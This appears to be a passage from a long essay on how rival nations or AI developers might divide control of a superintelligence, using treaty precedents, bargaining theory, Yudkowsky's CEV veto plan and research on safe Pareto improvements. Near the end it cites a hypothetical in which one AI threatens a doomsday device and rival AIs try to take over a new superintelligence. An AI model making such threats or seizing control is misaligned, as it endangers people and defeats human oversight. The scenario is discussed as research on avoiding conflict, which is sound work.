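Singer took the claim about past damage seriously. His essay *A new world*, published by BBVA OpenMind, compares rich countries to a corporation that has polluted a river and that people expect to clean it up and compensate the victims. Most of the carbon dioxide that rich countries emitted over the past century is still in the air. But Singer favoured equal shares for each person in future, partly because he thought the rule's simplicity made it a suitable political compromise. Rich countries wouldn't have to pay for the past, and poor countries would get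 room to grow or spare permits to sell.

In practice, governments would receive the permits under this rule, with quotas based on population. That would give them a reason to want more people. Singer therefore proposed basing the quotas on the UN's existing projection of each country's population in 2050, so that a later rise in a country's birth rate wouldn't increase its quota.

Like Habryka, Singer accepted some unfairness for the sake of a simple rule that people might agree to. Climate negotiators had more than two decades to adopt Singer's rule, and it had powerful supporters. India argued for equal rights per person, and in 2007 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, said countries' emissions per person should converge over the long term.

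In 1997, Brazil proposed dividing emissions cuts among industrial countries according to how much each had contributed to global warming. Greenhouse Development Rights (2010) presents its scheme as "more fair" than equal emissions per person. The scheme bases a country's obligations on its past emissions and on its people's income above a threshold. Rich people therefore add to their country's obligations even if the country is poor, but poor people add nothing.

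The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions targets for industrial countries as percentages of what each had emitted in a base year, usually 1990. The European Union agreed to cut its emissions by 8 percent, the United States by 7 and Japan by 6. A country that had polluted more in 1990 could therefore pollute more later. Because its economy had shrunk since 1990, Russia could expect to meet its target without effort and have permits left to sell. Developing countries had no targets, and the United States never ratified the agreement.

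Equal shares per person would have required much deeper cuts from the United States. According to University of Colorado course notes, the country has 4.2 percent of the world's people and produces nearly 14 percent of its emissions. Even if global emissions stayed at their current level, each American would be allowed only 30 percent of what they emit now. If global emissions fell to their 1990 level, each American would be allowed less than a fifth. Because Singer's rule is simple, Americans could easily calculate what they would lose.

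Schelling didn't think governments would agree on a simple rule for dividing emissions, though his work on focal points might have led him to expect one. In his 2005 essay *What Makes Greenhouse Sense?*, he explains why he refused to sign a statement by 2,000 economists calling for tradable national quotas. The quotas would have been worth trillions of dollars, and nearly 200 countries had no agreed criteria for dividing them. Nor did they know how much there was to divide, since the acceptable total of emissions for the coming century might be 500 billion tons or 2,000 billion. He also noted that any country that sold spare permits would reveal that its quota had been too generous.

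The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided the choice by letting each country decide its own contribution to cutting emissions. Under Article 4, each country submits a new contribution every five years, which is supposed to go further than the last. Article 2 mentions equity and countries' different responsibilities and capabilities, but the agreement doesn't convert these into tons of emissions. It followed 23 years of talks that began with the UN's climate convention in 1992, and almost every government joined.

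As in Schelling's demand game, the claims added up to more than the whole. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the pledges, if countries kept them all, would lead to 2.3 to 2.5 degrees Celsius of warming, while the agreement aims for well below 2. The players in the game would get nothing, but excessive claims on the atmosphere do gradual damage, so governments can make them for decades and keep negotiating. By contrast, two developers that each claimed the final say over a superintelligence could not both have it, even briefly.

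### Dividing Marshall Plan aid

Schelling thought a better model for climate policy was the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe after the Second World War. He told the Richmond Fed in an interview that he had joined the programme's staff in 1948.

At first, the United States decided how to divide Marshall Plan aid, roughly $5 billion for the first fifteen months. After that, the recipients had to propose a division. Equal amounts per country or per person would have made little sense, because the recipients ranged from Britain to Iceland and Turkey and differed in wealth, war damage and the goods they needed.

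Each government submitted detailed accounts of its expected spending, trade, livestock, railway repairs and rationed butter and petrol. Teams of senior officials then questioned one another and revised their claims, knowing that more for one country meant less for the rest. Schelling writes that "relevant criteria" emerged, but "there was never any formula." The governments came close to agreeing but did not. The secretary general of the recipients' organisation and the representative of Belgium, which wasn't asking for aid, then suggested a division, and the governments promptly accepted it.

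NATO's members used the same method in 1951 and 1952 to divide the burden of defence, and many of the same officials took part. They again nearly agreed, and this time three people, including the American representative, proposed the final division.

These cases qualify Schelling's earlier example of UNRRA, the relief agency funded by a flat 1 percent of national product, by showing that governments can agree on a complicated division if they trust one another enough to show one another their accounts. The governments also had a strong incentive to agree, because the United States was paying and insisted on it. Schelling points out that climate negotiations have no such "angel". Rival AI developers don't have one either, and they would be far more reluctant than the Marshall Plan's recipients to let competitors inspect their plans.

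### Which unit won

The table compares the settlements. The times are approximate and depend on where one starts counting.

| | Rival claims | Settlement | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Persons, states, contributions | One house by population, one by state | 7 weeks |
| UN General Assembly | States, great powers | One vote per state, with vetoes in another body | 10 months |
| IMF votes | States, contributors | Mostly by quota, with a small equal part | 15 months |
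| EU Council | Persons, states | A majority by both counts | 11 years |
| Satellite orbits | States, first users | Equal allotments in some bands, first come in others | 9 years |
| Seabed income | Persons, states, poorer countries | None yet | 55 years so far |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | Persons, states, past emissions | Each state sets its own contribution | 23 years |
| Marshall Plan aid | Countries' different needs | A negotiated division without a formula | Months for each round |

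Negotiators facing rival rules usually settled on a mixture, sometimes after a long delay. Only the seabed formula is still undecided, though climate negotiators reached agreement by giving up on a common rule. The number of rival units doesn't by itself explain the delays. The Philadelphia convention had three and finished in seven weeks, while the EU had two and took eleven years. The Americans met in secret and feared that their confederation would collapse, whereas European governments could carry on under the Treaty of Nice.

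When the parties divided votes, states did better than persons or contributors, which is unsurprising because governments or state delegations did the negotiating. But only the General Assembly relies on equal state votes alone, and its votes decide relatively little. Where votes have more force, governments added something to equal state votes, such as population in the EU, quotas in the IMF and vetoes in the Security Council.

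These bodies used or proposed population, income, need and contributions as the basis for dividing money, and none divided it equally among states. The satellite plan comes closest to giving states equal shares of something valuable, but it divides positions in orbit. Negotiators counted people when setting shares, but the votes, permits or money went to governments and never directly to people. These settlements offer many precedents for a superintelligence that paid governments or gave them votes, but no real precedent for one that gave weight to each person's wishes.

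These precedents are a weaker guide to bargaining without talks. In every case, the parties could make offers, form committees and give something extra to whoever held out, such as two more seats for the Soviet Union or a delay for Poland. This bargaining produced their final figures, such as three fifths of the enslaved population, 65 percent of Europeans or 5.5 percent of the IMF's votes. Rivals who couldn't talk might all think of combining persons and states, but they would have little chance of choosing the same numbers.

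The list also overrepresents successful negotiations, because failed ones leave no treaty to study. The parties could usually tolerate delay, since without an agreement they kept an old voting rule or went on emitting as before. A developer that expected a rival to finish first would not have eleven years to settle the thresholds.

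## Combining the rules or agreeing on how to choose among them

Parties who see the appeal of all three equal-share rules could average them, use different rules for different powers, or agree on a procedure for choosing among them. A superintelligence might also create so much wealth that the choice hardly matters.

### Averaging the rules

In the four-nation example, averaging the equal shares per person, per nation and per developer gives A 33.9 percent, B 29.4 percent, C 15 percent and D 21.7 percent. Every nation gets something, and governments have combined such rules before, as in the US Congress and the EU Council.

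Giving each of the three rules a third of the weight looks as natural as splitting $100 evenly in Schelling's game, but only to parties who agree on which rules to average.

| Rules in the average | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 33.9 | 29.4 | 15 | 21.7 |
| Per person and per nation | 17.5 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 32.5 |
| Per person and per developer | 38.3 | 31.7 | 10 | 20 |
| Per nation and per developer | 45.8 | 29.2 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

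A's share varies between 17.5 and 45.8 percent, so A has good reason to dispute what goes into the average. D could list "every living person" and "every living adult" as separate rules, which would give half the weight to counting people, much as splitting a company would get it a second share. Even if the list is fixed, A will want all the weight on developers and D will want it all on people, so agreeing on weights can be as hard as agreeing on a rule.

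The average also falls well short of the 56.7 percent that A can expect from racing. A weighted average would match that figure only if the per-developer rule had about 80 percent of the weight and the other two rules shared the rest. B would accept the equal average, because it gives B slightly more than the 28.3 percent it can expect from a race.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *The Averaging Mechanism*, studies a step-by-step procedure for combining the different rules that two bargainers favour. Each bargainer does best by choosing the rule that gives it everything, whatever the other chooses. If they are dividing a fixed total and get nothing without a deal, averaging those two demands gives them half each.

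The same thing happens with more parties. If each of the four nations submits a division and they adopt the average, each will ask for 100 percent and get 25. If three developers do this, each gets a third. Averaging proposals therefore gives equal shares to whoever is allowed to propose, and the parties still have to decide who that is.

### A veto for contributors

Yudkowsky's plan on the Arbital page gives everyone equal weight in a superintelligence's goals but lets the people who built it reject the result. He imagines that 90 percent of humanity, even after learning more and thinking longer, would want a world where they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. The AI's sponsors might be in the horrified minority. His plan has four stages:

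1. The AI works out the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of everyone alive.
2. It then extrapolates only the contributors, weighted by how much they contributed. They approve or reject the first result as a whole and can't amend it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's thinking that would disregard other people if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this fallback CEV too.
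4. If they reject the fallback, the AI shuts down safely. People then reconsider, or follow a plan they agreed on beforehand.

The contributors might reject a tolerable result in the hope of a better one. Yudkowsky would therefore have the AI remove such calculations from their extrapolated reasoning, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. The AI would also remove everyone else's worries about the veto, which might otherwise lead them to favour the contributors. He defends the fallback's filter as poetic justice, because people who think it is fine to act without regard for others can't complain when others exclude that part of them.

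The plan combines equal shares per person with a veto weighted by contribution. It gives no role to nations and doesn't treat developers equally. It has an advantage over averaging, because the contributors' exact weights matter only when they disagree about what is horrible. Rivals could anticipate the general arrangement without guessing the same percentages.

But they would still need to know who the contributors are. Yudkowsky suggests measuring contribution by some mix of what people did, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and what they did as a share of what they could have done. This doesn't settle whether to count a government that supplied chips or a novelist whose books were in the training data. A losing developer may have contributed nothing to the winner's project and so have no veto. The plan also doesn't specify how to add up the contributors' votes. If contributions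 were proportional to the number of developers and a simple majority could reject a result, A would control the veto alone.

Even then, A would have only 10 percent of the weight in the AI's goals, so the veto wouldn't make up for giving up what A could expect from a race. After a shutdown, the project would still have its staff and computers, and could try again with a design it preferred.

### Different units for different stakes

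The parties could also divide income per person and votes per nation. Each rule would then apply where its case is strongest, since people can spend money and governments are used to voting as equals. A would get 10 percent of the income and D would get 40 percent, and each would get 25 percent of the votes.

Such a package can be better for both than applying the average of the two rules to everything. Suppose A cares four times as much about votes as about income, and D cares four times as much about income as about votes. A values the package at 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 = 22, compared with 17.5 for the average. D values it at 37, compared with 32.5.

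The stakes are hard to keep separate. A, B and C have three of the four votes and could vote to take D's income. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree that votes can't change the income rule, and agree on what else votes can't change. If the superintelligence also has its own goals, whoever sets them may affect income and votes more than either rule does.

A package is also harder to guess than a single rule. Three rules can be assigned to three stakes (goals, votes and income) in 27 ways, six of which use each rule once. Equal votes per nation are easy to think of because they have precedent, but paying every person in the world the same amount has no comparable precedent.

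### When a smaller share is enough

Habryka was willing to accept almost any reasonable weighting because he thought a fight would be much worse. His position makes most sense if a modest share of a superintelligence would give a party most of what it wants.

Earlier, A had to be 87 percent sure that the other side would name equal shares per person before it should give way. That calculation assumed that twice the share is worth twice as much. If value instead grows with the square root of the share, four times the share is worth only twice as much, and the threshold is

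√66.7 / (√66.7 + √10) = 72 percent.

India's threshold for accepting equal national shares falls from 97 to 85 percent.

Diminishing returns affect the choice between sharing and racing even more. A's developers have a 56.7 percent chance of winning without a catastrophe. If A values a share at the square root of its percentage, full control is worth √100 = 10 and the race is worth 5.67, the same as a guaranteed share of 5.67² = 32.1 percent. The equal average of the three rules offers A 33.9 percent, so A would accept it, though it would still reject equal shares per nation or per person. Averaging and abundance can therefore together prevent a race that neither would prevent alone, but here the margin is less than two percentage points.

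These calculations don't fit the people the Arbital commenter had in mind, who have aims for the whole world. Someone who wants to fill the universe with a particular kind of society could value the thousandth galaxy as much as the first.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) has a simple model of such preferences. Ten billion people have $100 trillion to spend. Each gets diminishing returns from "basics" such as food, shelter and luxuries. Each also has a private project, either simulations of themselves or people living according to their own culture, and values it in proportion to its size, so they always have a use for more money. They also care slightly about something that everyone values, such as flourishing new civilisations. If they divide the money equally and don't coordinate, they spend $4 trillion on basics and $96 trillion on their private projects.

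The model's formula also shows how strongly such people might be tempted to fight. An equal share is worth about 260 units to each person, or 505 if everyone pools money for what they all value. Control of the whole $100 trillion is worth 2.5 trillion units. So even if failure would leave them with nothing, they should give up an equal share and gamble on taking everything if their chance of success is better than about one in five billion, and the head of a leading AI company has much better odds than that.

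Forethought more hopefully concludes that spreading power widely makes it worthwhile for people to pool their resources. In the model, pooling is worthwhile only with at least five billion participants, which favours equal shares per person over shares for 193 governments or three developers. Forethought thinks a few thousand or a few million might be enough in reality, and is very unsure what people's long-run preferences will look like. But this argument appeals mainly to people who don't expect to win the race.

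Being easy to satisfy can also be a disadvantage in bargaining. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) models two players who each choose how tough to be, where toughness raises the risk that talks break down. In this model, the more risk-averse player ends up with less. A government with strongly diminishing returns would have reason to hide them and pretend to have cosmic ambitions.

### AI negotiators with different ideas of fairness

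Rivals may leave the bargaining to AI systems, but two companies could train those systems to follow different principles. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this problem normative disagreement. Both systems try to cooperate, but they use different standards to choose how.

Their simplest example is a game in which two players must choose the same concert, Bach or Stravinsky, or get nothing.

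| | First player gets | Second player gets | Standard that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose Bach** | 4 | 1 | Largest total |
| **Both choose Stravinsky** | 2 | 2 | Best result for whoever gets less |
| **A coin toss decides** | 3 on average | 1.5 on average | Largest product of gains |

Each standard is impartial, because swapping the players' names would not change its result. Settling the dispute by coin toss would not be neutral, because the toss is itself the best choice under a third standard, John Nash's. If the payoffs were instead 3 and 2 for one concert and 2 and 3 for the other, the coin toss would be the best choice under every impartial standard. Nations with different populations and numbers of developers are more like the players in the table. A lottery among the three equal-share rules would give each nation, on average, the same share as averaging the rules,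 so nations that disagreed about the weights would also disagree about the odds.

Stastny and colleagues tested how well AI agents cooperate with partners they didn't train with. Independently trained agents usually cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate. In games with several cooperative outcomes, agents did slightly worse if they shared a standard for choosing among them, and much worse if their standards differed. One learning method had no explicit standard, but agents from separate training runs still settled on different outcomes and failed to coordinate when paired.

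A second coin game revealed another danger, that one side can mistake the other's idea of fairness for cheating. Two players could collect a shared coin only by moving onto it together, which produced the largest total but favoured one player. Another coin was available to only one of them. An agent that cared about inequality would sometimes let the disadvantaged player take that coin. An agent that cared only about the total treated taking it as cheating and punished the other player. Similarly, a government that follows equal shares per person might see a rival's claim to an equal national share as a grab for power, even though the rival sincerely considers it fair.

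Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable standards. When such an agent noticed that its partner was following another standard in the set, it picked again at random instead of punishing. Coordination then failed only if the two agents' sets didn't overlap. But flexible agents were easy to exploit, because an agent that accepted either of two standards ended up following the one its partner insisted on. In the dispute over equal shares, D could therefore help prevent a race by announcing that it would accept any of the three rules. However, A would then have a strong reason to insist on equal shares per developer, which would leave C and D with nothing.

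These were small games between two players, and each agent knew the other's rewards. More recent studies of language models suggest that differences in bargaining style persist in more capable systems. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people made concessions because of fairness norms, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Agents built to maximise their gains often rejected offers. Very different behaviour could produce similar totals.

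Rival language models might share a sense of fairness because their developers train them on much of the same human writing. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews evidence that fairness in how language models bargain comes from this early training, which does not guarantee it. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which further training to maximise reward destroyed the symmetry between negotiators. A developer that trained its negotiator to win could therefore remove the shared norm that would have helped it reach a deal.

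The parties could instead agree on a formal procedure for choosing between rules, but the choice of procedure may decide the result. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, describes a game in which any number of players can each propose any bargaining rule, and the outcome is Nash's solution. Naeve-Steinweg's averaging procedure leads to the Raiffa solution. Parties who can work this out in advance will argue about the procedure as they would have argued about the rules. Yudkowsky's two scientists could agree on a method because neither knew what result it would give, but A can calculate its share under most methods in a few minutes.

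### Making disagreement less harmful

Another approach is to leave the dispute over rules open and reduce the damage if each side insists on its own rule. One way to do this is a "safe Pareto improvement". A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, and it is safe if this is true however the parties would otherwise have bargained.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with an example in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament lets a commission decide whether to demand it, and if both commissions send armies to do so, the countries go to war. The parliaments can instead tell the commissions to send only the country's leader, and to treat a clash between leaders as just as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same choice as before, so they should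 demand the desert in the same circumstances, but a clash no longer does any harm.

The same method could work for two sides that insist on different equal rules. Suppose North has most of the developers and South has most of the people. Equal shares per developer would give North 70 percent of the stake and South 30 percent, and equal shares per person would give the reverse. Each side has a delegate who can insist on its favourite rule or give way. If both give way, they split the stake evenly. If both insist, they race, with equal chances of winning and a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both sides consider catastrophe twice as bad as full control is good, so the race is worth 0.425 × 100 − 0.15 × 200 = 12.5 to each. The table lists North's payoff first.

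| | South insists | South gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **North insists** | 12.5, 12.5 | 70, 30 |
| **North gives way** | 30, 70 | 50, 50 |

Now suppose North and South make a binding agreement that if both delegates insist, a coin toss will decide which rule applies. The toss is worth 50 to each side on average, but each side tells its delegate to treat it as worth only 12.5. The delegates then face the same numbers as before and should make the same choices. The result changes only if both would have insisted, in which case each side gains 37.5 on average.

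The instruction to undervalue the coin toss is essential. Delegates who valued it at 50 would always insist, because giving way to an insistent opponent yields only 30. If North had expected South to give way, North would then average 50 instead of 70 and would refuse the arrangement.

Both sides have to assume that the delegates will treat two games with the same structure in the same way, but neither has to accept the other's idea of fairness or predict how the delegates will behave. Each side must also be able to see the other's instructions and know that they are binding. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies a less demanding kind of commitment, which others can check afterwards. But a developer that already controls a superintelligence may not care whether its rivals find out that it broke a promise.

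The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, applies the idea to a superintelligence in its 2026 research agenda. In its example, one AI demands half the weight in a new superintelligence's values. Another demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that if the demands clash, both will try to take over without using the device. This avoids the worst outcome, but they would then fight for control instead of dividing it.

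Making a clash less harmful could encourage both sides to demand more. North might choose a tougher delegate once it knew that the worst result was a coin toss, and South, expecting this, might refuse to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that keep their original demands but "renegotiate" after a clash. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, under certain assumptions such programs can ensure that a clash leaves nobody worse off than if they had fully given way. If North and South each got exactly 30 after a clash, neither would gain by insisting when the other also insisted. The remaining 40 percent would be wasted, but 30 is still much better than 12.5.

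Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, suggest selling the gains from avoiding a clash to an outsider in advance. In this example, if both delegates insisted, North and South would still get 12.5 each, but there would be no race, and the outsider would get the other 75. The delegates wouldn't have to pretend that a clash was bad for both sides, because they would still lose from it. If each insisted 53 percent of the time, which is an equilibrium of the game in the table, both would insist in about 28 percent of cases. The outsider could then pay up to 21.3 for the right to the 75, or 10.7 to each side. This could work for income, but few governments would risk giving an outsider three quarters of the control over a superintelligence.

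Choosing a safe improvement can restart the original dispute. North might want a lottery weighted by developers instead of a fair coin, while South might want one weighted by people. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a side can accept whichever safe improvement the other demands and still expect to gain, and that a symmetric game may have an obvious symmetric choice. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared different kinds of improvement in 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing the players to pay each other made safe improvements much more common, but it also tended to make choosing among them harder. Still, the stakes in this second dispute are lower, because North and South would be arguing over how to divide a gain and would return to the original game if they failed to agree.

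### What open talks can settle

Rivals who can talk, like the treaty negotiators, don't all have to think of the same formula. They can bargain over how much weight to give the per-developer rule, define who counts as a contributor, and trade income for votes.

But talks can fail even if the parties can make binding agreements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that no deal will look attractive to both sides if each expects to get its way without one. Suppose North and South are each 90 percent sure that the other will give way. Each then expects to get 64.25 percent by insisting (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 12.5). Together that is 128.5 percent, so no division can satisfy them both. This happens whenever both are more than about 65 percent sure that the other will yield. Each also has a reason to exaggerate its confidence, so asking them what they expect may not help.

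These parties lack a shared view of what will happen if they don't agree. A single obvious division could provide one. Safe improvements work without one, because both North and South can accept the coin toss even if each expects the other to give way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this reasoning to procedures in general. It is sometimes possible to show that one procedure is better for everyone without knowing how people would behave under either.

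Salience also still influences people and AI systems even when they can talk to each other. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that language-model negotiators could work out what the other side valued but rarely gained an advantage from this. Their agreements depended heavily on the opening offers instead. If governments used such negotiators, whichever rule was proposed first could have a large and arbitrary influence on the result.

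Talks among only some of the parties could still help the others coordinate. If the United States and its allies negotiated and published a formula, China would only have to decide whether the others would follow it and whether its own share was better than a race, instead of having to come up with the same percentages independently. The formula could stand out more than any of the three equal-share rules, even if nobody would have guessed it beforehand.
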